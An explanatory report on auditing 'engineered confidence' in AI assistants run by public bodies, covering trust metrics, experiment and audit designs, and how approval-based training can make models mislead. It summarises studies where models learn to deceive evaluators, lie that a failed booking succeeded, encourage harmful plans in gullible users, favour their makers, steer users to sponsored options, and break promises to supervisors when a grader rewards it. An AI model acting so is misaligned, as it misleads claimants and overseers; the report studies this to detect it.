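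The formula fails if everyone or no one in a group relies on the agency, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add half a person to the count and one to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this fix when measuring how well people spot AI teammates. If all 50 people in a group rely on the good agency, H becomes 50.5/51, or 99%.

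*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied d′ and c to AI advice, reanalysing ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with someone, people took its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any. That reluctance is the opposite of the bias a soothing assistant would produce. Adding explanations to the advice did not clearly improve people's overall ability to tell good advice from bad.

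### When readiness to trust pays

Berger and colleagues show that leaning towards trust helps people when the AI is more accurate than they are, and something similar holds for agencies. Half the agencies in the experiment are poor, but suppose that nine in ten real agencies are good. People would then make the right choice 79% of the time with the fact sheet (90% × 80% + 10% × 70%) and 84% of the time with the soothing assistant.

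This is the best case an agency could make for soothing people, and it is a respectable one. In a country with good public services, engineered confidence would bring more people to the right decision. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) may contain a real example of this pattern. Explanations raised people's appropriate reliance on an AI's advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they had no detectably different effect on how often people followed right advice and wrong advice, so the study did not show that they helped anyone tell the two apart. When most of the advice is right, a score for right decisions can rise just because people follow advice more often.

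The argument is weaker once the costs of wrong decisions are counted. Wrongly trusting the poor agency costs a participant £3, while wrongly distrusting the good one costs her £1. If nine in ten agencies were good, people would take home an average of £8.63 after the fact sheet and £8.60 after the soothing assistant, so the extra right decisions would earn them nothing. The people who happen to have the poor agency also bear the whole loss. A study should therefore report d′, c and the cost of each kind of error separately, rather than as one score.

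### Beliefs against outcomes

Participants also estimate probabilities, because their choices show only roughly how confident they are. Someone who turns down the adviser may be almost certain of the agency or only just persuaded. Suppose the good agency decides 90% of appeals on time and the poor one 50%. People who read the fact sheet expect 82% and 58%, while people who talked to the soothing assistant expect 88% and 80%. The second group is closer to the truth about the good agency but overrates the poor one by 30 percentage points.

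In their 2004 account of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See distinguish calibration from resolution. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely that trust distinguishes one level of ability from another. The two agencies differ by 40 points, but readers of the fact sheet see a difference of 24 points, or 60% of it, and users of the assistant see 8 points, or 20%. Someone who expected 70% from every agency in the country would be right on average but would have no resolution, so she couldn't help a friend decide whether to hire an adviser.

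An agency could measure calibration among its real claimants by asking them, before the decision, how likely it is to arrive on time, then comparing their answers with what happens. If they are well calibrated, about 80% of the claimants who said 80% will get their decision on time. If only 55% do, they were too confident, and the agency can check whether those who had used the assistant were more overconfident than those who hadn't. The comparison would be much fairer if the agency had chosen at random who saw the assistant, since people who seek out a chatbot may differ from other claimants.

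People can only be as accurate as their information allows, so it helps to know how well they could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's performance with the best possible use of their own earlier judgement and the AI's recommendation. In the experiment with the adviser, if half the agencies were good and half poor, someone who used the facts perfectly would take home £8.50 on average. People who read the fact sheet would average £7.95, and people who used the soothing assistant £7.40. The assistant would therefore double the average loss from misplaced trust and distrust, from 55p to £1.10.

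### Who changes their mind

Average results do not reveal whose mind the assistant changed. Someone who relies on the good agency after a conversation may have meant to all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people decide, see the AI's advice, and decide again. They then calculate two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance**: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
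- **Relative self-reliance**: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept to her answer.

In one experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI that the researchers had set up to be right half the time. Some people also saw explanations showing which words had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 30% without explanations and 39% with them, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Relative self-reliance hardly differed (72% and 69%). Trust in the AI, rated on a seven-point scale, also hardly differed (4.45 and 4.40), so the trust ratings alone would not have shown any effect.

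In the agency experiment, everyone would read the fact sheet and make a first choice, and some would then talk to the assistant and choose again. Suppose there are 100 people at each agency, with the numbers in the table. After the fact sheet, 20 people wrongly distrust the good agency and 70 rightly distrust the poor one. If the soothing assistant urges all of them to rely on the agency and nobody moves the other way, 10 of the 20 correct their mistake, so relative AI reliance is 50%. But 40 of the 70 wrongly switch to relying on the poor agency and only 30 keep their correct choice, so relative self-reliance is 43%.

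The ratios leave out the 30 people who had already decided to rely on the poor agency. The assistant agreed with them, so they count as neither persuaded nor misled. An honest assistant could have warned them, and for a public body, failing to do so matters as much as the other failures. The full count of choices before and after should appear next to the ratios.

### Revealing the instructions

After the final choice, the researchers can test whether participants still trust the assistant once they know how it was set up. They show participants the real system prompt, the list of documents the assistant could use, and the reason for its wording, such as officials having kept the version that scored highest for trust. Participants then estimate and choose again. Their answers provide a measurement for the disclosure test, which is otherwise a thought experiment about whether a message would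 still work on someone who knew its aim and method.

People may change their answers just because they are asked twice, so a random half should read an equally long and dull text about how the assistant searches for documents instead of the system prompt. Most people have also never seen a system prompt, and even a harmless one may look sinister. The researchers therefore need some participants whose assistant had a harmless instruction, such as to give the record whether it is good or bad. If trust falls further among people who had the soothing assistant, only that extra fall is evidence against it.

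Trust that survives the reveal may still be unwarranted, because a gentle voice can keep soothing people who know why the agency chose it. Some people may trust the agency more because it was frank about its methods. So researchers have to break the results down by agency again. Suppose that after the reveal, reliance on the poor agency drops from 70% to 35%, and reliance on the good one from 90% to 75%. Then d′ recovers from 0.76 to about 1.06, still below the 1.37 of the fact sheet. Half of the reliance on the poor agency had depended on people not knowing what the assistant was for. But some people now also distrust an agency that deserves their trust, because they were soothed first and told why later.

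The corrections in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues resembled this reveal, because participants also learned that the AI had misled them. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points. That is encouraging, but the correction combined the disclosure with a rebuttal of the false claims, and either might account for most of the drop. In the agency experiment, the researchers should reveal the instructions, take the measurements, and only then explain which agency was good.

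### What could go wrong

The experiment needs a record that people agree on, and many institutions do not have one. Researchers can easily count an appeals office's late decisions, but they cannot easily tell how often it is fair, and the cases that reach a tribunal are not typical. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers on AI and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by whoever has the power to define it. An agency that paid for a study would have a strong incentive to define its record by punctuality. The researchers should settle the definition before they see any results, preferably with an outside body such as an ombudsman, and should limit their conclusions to the task they measured.

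Invented agencies avoid this problem because the researchers decide what the record is, but participants have no experience with these agencies and know nobody who works there. Research on AI advice has similar weaknesses. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used novices and seven simulated the AI. In about half, the researchers admitted that their participants or tasks were a poor match for real decisions. A reasonable compromise is to use the true records of real regional offices with the names removed. This keeps the records real, though participants still have no history with the office.

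People's stated trust only weakly predicts their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on an AI did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in what they did. A £10 claim is a better test than a questionnaire, but much less is at stake than with a disability payment, and people may be more careful, or more frightened, when their rent depends on the answer.

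The sample size needed is another difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in d′ from 1.37 to 0.76, a study needs about 180 people in each of the four groups, or around 700 in all. A real change of wording would probably reduce d′ by much less, and detecting a fall of 0.15 would take more than 10,000 people. Researchers could use fewer people by having each one judge several agencies, but participants who see a good record next to a bad one may guess the study's purpose and become unusually alert.

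Pooling people who start with very different levels of trust can also hide how well they discriminate. In a trusting group, 95% might rely on the good agency and 61% on the poor one, while in a suspicious group of the same size, 39% and 5% do. Each group has a d′ of 1.37. Pooling them gives 67% and 33%, and a d′ of only 0.88, although nobody has become worse at telling the agencies apart. Researchers should therefore measure trust before the experiment and report results for each group. The same assistant may also help one group and harm another. A cheerful tone might bring cynical claimants to an agency that would treat them well, but persuade trusting ones to give up an adviser they need.

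Finally, half of the participants deal with a poor agency, and the soothing assistant will mislead some of them. In the study of consistently wrong assistants, participants learned from the consent form that the experiment involved some deception, and afterwards they received the correct answer to every question they had seen. False beliefs about an invented agency should do little harm, but they may affect beliefs about real ones. Costello and colleagues found that arguing for one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others that the conversation had not mentioned. Researchers should therefore use the debriefing to check whether participants have changed their minds about real public bodies, and correct them if so.

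With real claimants, an agency can compare its current assistant with one that gives them more of the record. It should not assign people with real appeals to an assistant it expects to mislead them, because a debriefing cannot undo a missed deadline or a lost payment.

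## How can engineered confidence be found in an AI's answers?

An auditor who studies only the assistant's answers doesn't need the hundreds of participants that an experiment on people requires, and she doesn't risk misleading anyone. She can ask the same question a thousand times and look for facts that the answers leave out. She can also change the agency's name or record, or delete an instruction to build trust, and see whether the answers change.

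These tests show what an assistant attempts, which is a poor guide to its effect on people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the two separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade some of the participants about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One system prompt told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. Another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique under the first prompt and 8.8% under the second. Yet the two prompts often changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. An audit of answers can therefore show that an assistant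 gives reassuring answers about a bad agency, but not whether people believe them.

### Changing the record

The record swap copies a thought experiment by Jacovi and colleagues, altering only the agency's performance to see whether anything else changes. The auditor needs a test copy of the assistant with the same model, system prompt and documents. In one document, she changes the share of appealed decisions that tribunals overturned from 8% to 58%. She then asks each version 100 times, in fresh sessions, whether the agency handles appeals fairly. The table shows an invented pair of answers.

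| Record in the documents | The assistant's answer |
|---|---|
| Tribunals overturned 8% of appealed decisions | "Experienced staff review every appeal carefully, and tribunals rarely disagree with them." |
| Tribunals overturned 58% of appealed decisions | "Experienced staff review every appeal carefully, and you can go to an independent tribunal if you disagree." |

The second answer leaves out the bad figure and mentions a legal right instead. Software comparing the two answers would report a change, but a claimant would probably feel about as confident after reading either one. So the auditor should score the impression each answer leaves, using readers who don't know which record the assistant had.

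Suppose these readers find 92 of the 100 answers reassuring when the record is good and 88 when it is poor. The reassurance then has a likelihood ratio of 92/88, or about 1.05, so a claimant learns almost nothing about the agency from it. If only 10 of the answers about the poor record were reassuring, the ratio would be 9.2.

Deleting the record altogether is also a useful test, because a good assistant should then admit that it has no figures. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran all three versions on shopping assistants. They controlled what the assistant knew about a feature the customer wanted, and compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after further training to satisfy users. The table shows how often the model claimed the product had the feature.

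| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The claim had been 7.4 times as likely for products with the feature as for products without it, and this likelihood ratio fell to 1.4. The bottom row most closely matches a benefits assistant that can draw only on the agency's own website. These were small models trained for immediate satisfaction, so the percentages do not carry over to a government assistant in 2026, but the same study design can be used on one.

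In a record swap, the assistant's answer may stay the same because its search never found the edited document. The reassurance is still groundless, but the agency would have to fix the search as well as the wording, so the auditor should log the passages the model received. A model may also detect that a planted figure contradicts what it learned in training about a real agency. Passing the test shows only that the assistant's answers follow its documents, which may be wrong.

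### An index of indifference

Liang and colleagues take their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They measure it with a Bullshit Index:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the strength of the model's belief in a statement and whether it asserts the statement. To measure belief, the researchers give the model a multiple-choice question and read off the probability it assigns to each answer. An index of 0 means that the model's claims follow its beliefs exactly, or reverse them exactly, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means that claims and beliefs are unrelated. Training for satisfaction raised the index by 0.285.

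The index has limited use for auditing a public body. It requires probabilities that many commercial services do not reveal. It also compares claims with the model's beliefs instead of the facts, so an assistant that believed an agency's inaccurate brochure could score well while misleading people. The index is undefined for an assistant that answers yes to every question, because a correlation requires both claims and beliefs to vary.

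Their list of four kinds of bullshit is easier to apply. In a benefits assistant, empty rhetoric would be "We put people at the heart of everything we do." Weasel words would be "Many claimants find that the process generally works well." An unverified claim would be "Our reviewers are impartial", with no evidence given. Paltering would be answering a question about fairness with a true figure about punctuality.

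In the shopping test, all four became more common after training, and paltering and unverified claims increased most. Paltering also harmed customers' decisions most, and its estimated harm nearly doubled, while empty rhetoric had no detectable effect. An auditor with little time should probably look for paltering before empty rhetoric, although empty rhetoric might do more to raise confidence in an institution than to sell a product.

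### Changing the name

A name swap changes the institution and keeps the facts the same. The auditor gives the benefits agency's assistant a report that an office lost 400 files, first under the agency's own name and then under the tax office's, and asks each time what the public should conclude. She scores the tone, the number of caveats, and whether the answer blames the institution, its staff or bad luck. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) defines this bias as a change that comes only from replacing the name in a text that already contains everything needed for the answer.

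The best evidence of such favouritism concerns the companies that build the models. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Other models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for language, content and completeness. Because the stories were real, they differed in more than the company involved, so the analysis allowed for some stories being worse than others and some models being less critical of every company.

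Models from four companies treated their own maker more leniently than others. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (total favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no evidence of favouritism. A user would be unlikely to notice effects this small in one conversation. Some of the favouritism was selective doubt about whether a story was genuine. A keyword search of answers from Anthropic's models flagged such doubt in 22% of answers about Anthropic stories, compared with 9% of those about other companies. Two of these Anthropic models were also the only ones that sometimes volunteered that they had a conflict of interest.

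*Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models favour their makers by attaching different companies' names to the same post about the future of AI. Not every model did. GPT-5.5 showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini leaned against Google. No published study appears to have run this kind of name swap on a public body's assistant, where the system prompt gives the model a second party to favour, the public body itself.

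The main danger with this test is a false alarm, because models can change their answers when anything in the prompt changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's sex in medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9% of the time. When they reworded a sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of the time. They also rechecked an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' sex and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

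Yang and colleagues propose rewording the original text by about as much as the swap alters it, and counting only the change in the AI's answers beyond what the rewording causes. The auditor should also check whether the remaining change consistently favours one side, since random changes go in both directions. Even with this method, Yang and colleagues found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

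Real names also carry information about an institution's record. If the tax office is known for losing files and the benefits agency is not, an assistant may reasonably treat the same report differently depending on which one is named. Invented names avoid this problem, but the assistant then has no operator to favour unless the auditor also puts the invented name in its system prompt.

### Looking for missing facts

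The omission audit is the only one of these tests an outsider can run in full on a live assistant. Before seeing any answers, the auditor lists the facts a claimant would need. She then asks an ordinary opening question, notes which facts appear in the answer, and asks directly about the rest. The table gives invented results from 100 conversations about appealing against a stopped payment.

| Fact | Appears unasked | Appears by the end, after direct questions |
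|---|---|---|
| The deadline for appealing | 97 | 99 |
| The agency decided 94% of appeals on time | 81 | 98 |
| Tribunals overturned 53% of the decisions they heard | 3 | 74 |
| Auditors found an office that was not reading medical evidence | 0 | 31 |

A short answer has to leave things out, so one missing fact means little. It is more informative to compare how often an assistant volunteers flattering and unflattering facts that matter about equally to the claimant. This assistant volunteers the punctuality figure in 81 conversations and the tribunal figure in 3, although the last column shows that it usually has the tribunal figure. The auditors' finding may be missing from its documents, which would be a separate fault and need a different fix.

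What a user asks for can greatly change an assistant's recommendation. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested booking assistants whose instructions favoured sponsored flights. Ten open-source models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. An assistant may therefore be able to answer fairly but do so only for people who know what to ask for, which a claimant who has never appealed before is unlikely to know.

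*RADAR* (2026) asked several models a plain question and two or three follow-ups about each of 20 government services, including unemployment benefits and contesting a tax assessment, and scored the answers for verifiability, specificity, depth and transparency. An auditor could reuse these questions and also check the answers against a list of unflattering facts.

Whoever writes that list largely decides the result, and an agency and a campaign group would write very different ones. Advice workers and an ombudsman could agree on the list in advance and publish it. The score also favours long answers. An assistant that recited thirty facts to a worried claimant would get full marks but help her very little. Counting only answers below a set length is a crude remedy, but it prevents the worst cases.

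### Removing the instruction

The last test compares an assistant whose system prompt tells it to build trust in the agency with an otherwise identical one without that instruction. The closest published work, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is about advertising. It tested 23 models as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt suggested favouring those airlines but did not require it. Eighteen of the models still recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, though it cost nearly twice as much.

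One mild sentence in a system prompt was enough to change what customers learned. When customers asked to book a different airline, the models often brought up the sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when a model mentioned the sponsored flight, it left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time. Some models also described the sponsored flight more warmly. The researchers chose the sponsors at random, so the airlines' merits cannot explain the warmer wording.

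Liang and colleagues got a similar result when they told models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. All four kinds of bullshit became more common, and unverified claims rose by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A model could obey an instruction to build trust by offering better evidence. To check whether it does, the auditor can compare answers with and without the instruction, using both a good record and a poor one. Suppose the model gives 100 answers for each record. Without the instruction, 80 are reassuring when the record is good and 25 when it is poor. With the instruction, the numbers are 95 and 85. The instruction has added 15 reassuring answers that the agency deserves and 60 that it does not, reducing the likelihood ratio from 3.2 to 1.1.

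Deleting a line also shortens the prompt, which may alter the answers by itself, so the comparison should replace the line with a neutral one of similar length. Finding no difference does not rule out engineered confidence, because the model may reassure people by default, or another line, such as "stay positive", may have the same effect. An auditor also cannot predict an instruction's effect by reading it. Two GPT models in the study by Wu and colleagues often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when instructed to serve only the customer.

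### Language models as judges

These tests produce thousands of answers, so auditors usually have another language model score them. Small technical faults can ruin the result. When Maier and colleagues rebuilt the advertising study from its published description, their judge model used up its word limit on private reasoning and returned nothing. The software recorded "unclear" every time, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of roughly 65%. In another test, the judge could see the assistant's private reasoning, found the word "sponsoring" there, and counted that as telling the customer about the sponsorship.

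An AI judge may also have its own biases. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer of two answers about 11 percentage points more often than people did, a bias that could favour long, soothing replies. It also found that most of the judges it tested favoured answers from their own model or a related one. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no extra preference for a judge's own or related models, and attributes the pattern to a preference for machine-written text in general. Finke and Casper found no sign that judges favoured their own developers, perhaps because the judges were not told which model had written each answer, a precaution that is easy to take.

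The harder problem is that people disagree about what they are judging. In the human studies by Liang and colleagues, volunteers' labels for the four kinds of bullshit matched only slightly more often than they would by chance. The AI judge's labels matched the majority's 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of the volunteers agreed. A judge model is therefore fairly safe for narrow questions, such as whether the answer gives the tribunal figure. The auditor should have people, including some claimants, score a random sample of answers for the impression they leave, and check the model's scores against theirs.

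### What existing benchmarks check

*DarkBench* (2025) tests chatbots for dark patterns, design tricks that work against the user. One category is brand bias, or favouritism towards the developer's own products. On average, dark patterns appeared in 48% of the 9,240 conversations with 14 models. A Gemini judge rated brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the GPT and Claude judges did. The brand bias test checks whether a chatbot promotes its developer, so an agency's assistant could pass while flattering the agency.

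Tests for the public sector mostly concentrate on accuracy, which is understandable given that chatbots at three American agencies have handled more than 70 million interactions, according to *CIVI* (2026), a framework for finding errors in civic information. In Britain, the Open Data Institute has published a benchmark of questions about public services. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that models in the institute's audit repeatedly failed to signal gaps in their knowledge. This failure is close to the missing-record version of the record swap. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a Dutch framework for choosing government models, warns that factual errors can erode public trust and gives political bias a lower priority. Accuracy tests will not detect the separate danger of trust that is too high for the institution's record.

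Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published the first results of a broader benchmark in October 2026. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its team put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. The questions ran from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. There were five criteria:

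- **Factuality**: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency**: whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty.
- **Timeliness**: whether the information is current.
- **Consistency**: whether the same question gets materially the same answer on different days and in different wordings.
- **Civic responsibility**: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

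Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated rules or figures as current, which matters when they affect someone's entitlements. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom even though the rules differ between its four nations. In a few cases, answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent. An audit that asks each question only once, as DarkBench did, would miss these inconsistencies.

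Full Fact tested general chatbots, not assistants that speak for an agency. It scored their answers but did not vary an institution's record or name, compare system prompts, or measure what readers came to believe. A chatbot that gave the right appeal deadline every day for ten weeks would score well even if it never mentioned how often tribunals overturn decisions. The criteria for transparency and balance might detect some flattery, but only if the questions prompted it.

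### Who should run the audits?

An agency should run these tests itself before each change to its assistant, because it has the access and can fix what it finds. But the officials who chose the wording have a stake in the result. Full Fact argues that AI companies should not be left to evaluate themselves, and the same applies to public bodies. In an earlier article, Full Fact complained that there was no independent, public-interest mechanism for evaluating such services. In New York, journalists exposed the MyCity chatbot's errors.

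Journalists and charities can run the omission audit and some name swaps on a live service, but not a full record swap. A national audit office or an ombudsman could do more if the law let it demand a test copy of the assistant. It could keep some questions secret so that the agency could not tune the assistant to them, then publish the answers. It should take its questions from real conversations where privacy allows, because models sometimes recognise a test. In Finke and Casper's study, at least 23 answers from two Claude models mentioned a suspicion of being tested.

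One audit is not enough, because the model behind the assistant can change while its name stays the same. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended sponsored flights 45% of the time, compared with the roughly 71% implied by the original study, and they suspect that OpenAI updated the model between the two studies.

Publishing system prompts would let many more people run these tests. With the prompt and the documents, a university could rebuild a fair approximation of the assistant and run all four without asking permission. Publication would also expose unannounced changes. Finke and Casper recall that xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to Grok's system prompt that screened out sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A dated public record of the prompt would have shown the change immediately.

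The main objection to publishing prompts is that they can help people get around fraud checks or other safeguards. An agency could withhold the sensitive lines from the public and show them to the auditor. A more awkward objection is that officials who know the prompt will be public may write a bland one and get the same effect by choosing the documents or selecting whichever draft scores best for trust. Publication would still be worthwhile, because an agency would probably hesitate to include "reassure claimants that appeals are fair" in a prompt it had to publish. But it cannot replace testing, since Gemini sometimes used manipulative techniques even when prompted not to deceive anyone.

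## Why would ordinary training produce engineered confidence?

Post-training can lead an assistant to produce engineered confidence even when nobody instructs it to build trust, because the training rewards answers people like, and people often cannot tell whether an answer is true.

### How approval becomes a reward

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score a model's answers or choose the better of two. The developer then trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, because paying people to judge every answer would cost too much. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

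*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time would approve it, and whether the reward model scores it highly. Training directly increases only the reward model's score. Correctness improves too if raters can recognise it.

A little algebra shows when they can't. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that raters approve, and b the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then:

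approval = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct and raters approve 80% of those. On an easy subject, raters approve only 20% of the wrong answers. Making the model 10 points more accurate then raises overall approval by 6 points, while getting raters to approve 10 points more of its wrong answers, by making them more convincing, raises it by 4. On a hard subject, where raters approve 70% of wrong answers, the same gain in accuracy raises approval by only 1 point, while the same gain in convincingness still raises it by 4.

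The sentence about experienced staff who review every appeal is an extreme case. A rater in a developer's office doesn't know what happens in a particular appeals office, so a and b are equal and the model gets no extra reward for telling the truth. It may still be rewarded for a confident tone, which it can easily produce without knowing anything about appeals.

### Answers that raters wrongly accept

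Wen and colleagues tested this with human evaluators. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who could program had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

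The table gives the change in approval after training, and how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
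| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained models invented statistics, picked out passages of the story that supported their answers, and contradicted themselves less when they were wrong. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

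These results became a standard example of the danger, but a later check found serious problems with them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The language model saw only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases was not enough to answer the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to argue well for a guess instead. They then reran one of the three experiments with a newer language model, gave both models the whole story, and told the language model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

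Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people, so the finding that evaluators were more easily fooled by those particular models still stands. But the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary training, because a developer would normally let the model read the story. Chandna and colleagues still think that training on human approval can teach models to mislead, and they say it has already happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' ratings.

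The flaw in the experiment is instructive for a public body because it resembles a situation the body could face. A claimant who rates an assistant's answer about the appeals office has not seen the office's files, and neither has the assistant. Wen and colleagues created a situation much like this, apparently without meaning to. The result may not always be bad. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. However, they count only a fall in accuracy as a failure, which would miss a model that became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

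### Learning from users' ratings

Developers can also train a chatbot on its users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had another language model play the users and give each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and they trained the assistant on these ratings over several rounds.

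The experiment most like a public service involved a booking assistant. When it tried to book a ticket, the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk people out of travelling ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?").

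A benefits assistant that submits appeals would have the same incentive. If the agency's system rejected the form and the assistant told the claimant that everything was fine, she would leave a good rating that evening and discover the problem after the deadline. The agency could largely remove this risk by showing her a receipt from the system itself.

In a simulated therapy service, some users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded it for encouraging harmful plans. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original model. An auditor who asked a benefits assistant all her questions in the same neutral voice could also miss such behaviour, because she would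 never sound like the claimants who are easiest to soothe.

Williams and colleagues also had another model remove bad conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then more often discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users rather than real people, and they acknowledge that the simulated ratings were sometimes unrealistic. The models were small, although the effect also appeared in one about three times as large. The simulations show that training on ratings can produce this behaviour if some users reward it, but they don't show how many claimants would reward it.

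### Training for warmth

Training that uses no ratings can also make an assistant less reliable. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, April 2026; first released in 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher instructed GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

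The warm models made 7.4 percentage points more errors on average. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Both are ordinary for a claimant. The woman whose payment stopped may well write that she is distraught and thinks she has three months to appeal, when she has only one.

Warmth seems to be the cause, because three of the models did about as well as their originals or better when trained on cold, terse versions of the same replies. All but one of the warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so an agency that looked only at those scores would see nothing wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may copy a human habit, since people often avoid contradicting each other to be kind. Raters who prefer warm answers to correct ones could strengthen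 that habit.

Simply instructing three models to be warm also often reduced their accuracy, though the drops were smaller and less consistent. This result matters more to most agencies, which write instructions but do not train models.

### Following the grader

Much recent training uses an automated grader, such as a set of tests that a program must pass, instead of a person's opinion. This removes some of the incentive to charm people, but a model may learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards, even if its developers wanted something else. When the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves identically to one that pursues what they want.

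Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, none of which had received safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and staff memos. For some copies, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and that users or OpenAI's leaders preferred another. For others, the documents reversed these preferences. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly. When the documents instead contrasted users' preferences with leaders', with no grader involved, the results changed much less over training.

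The researchers then did the same with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leaders want honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

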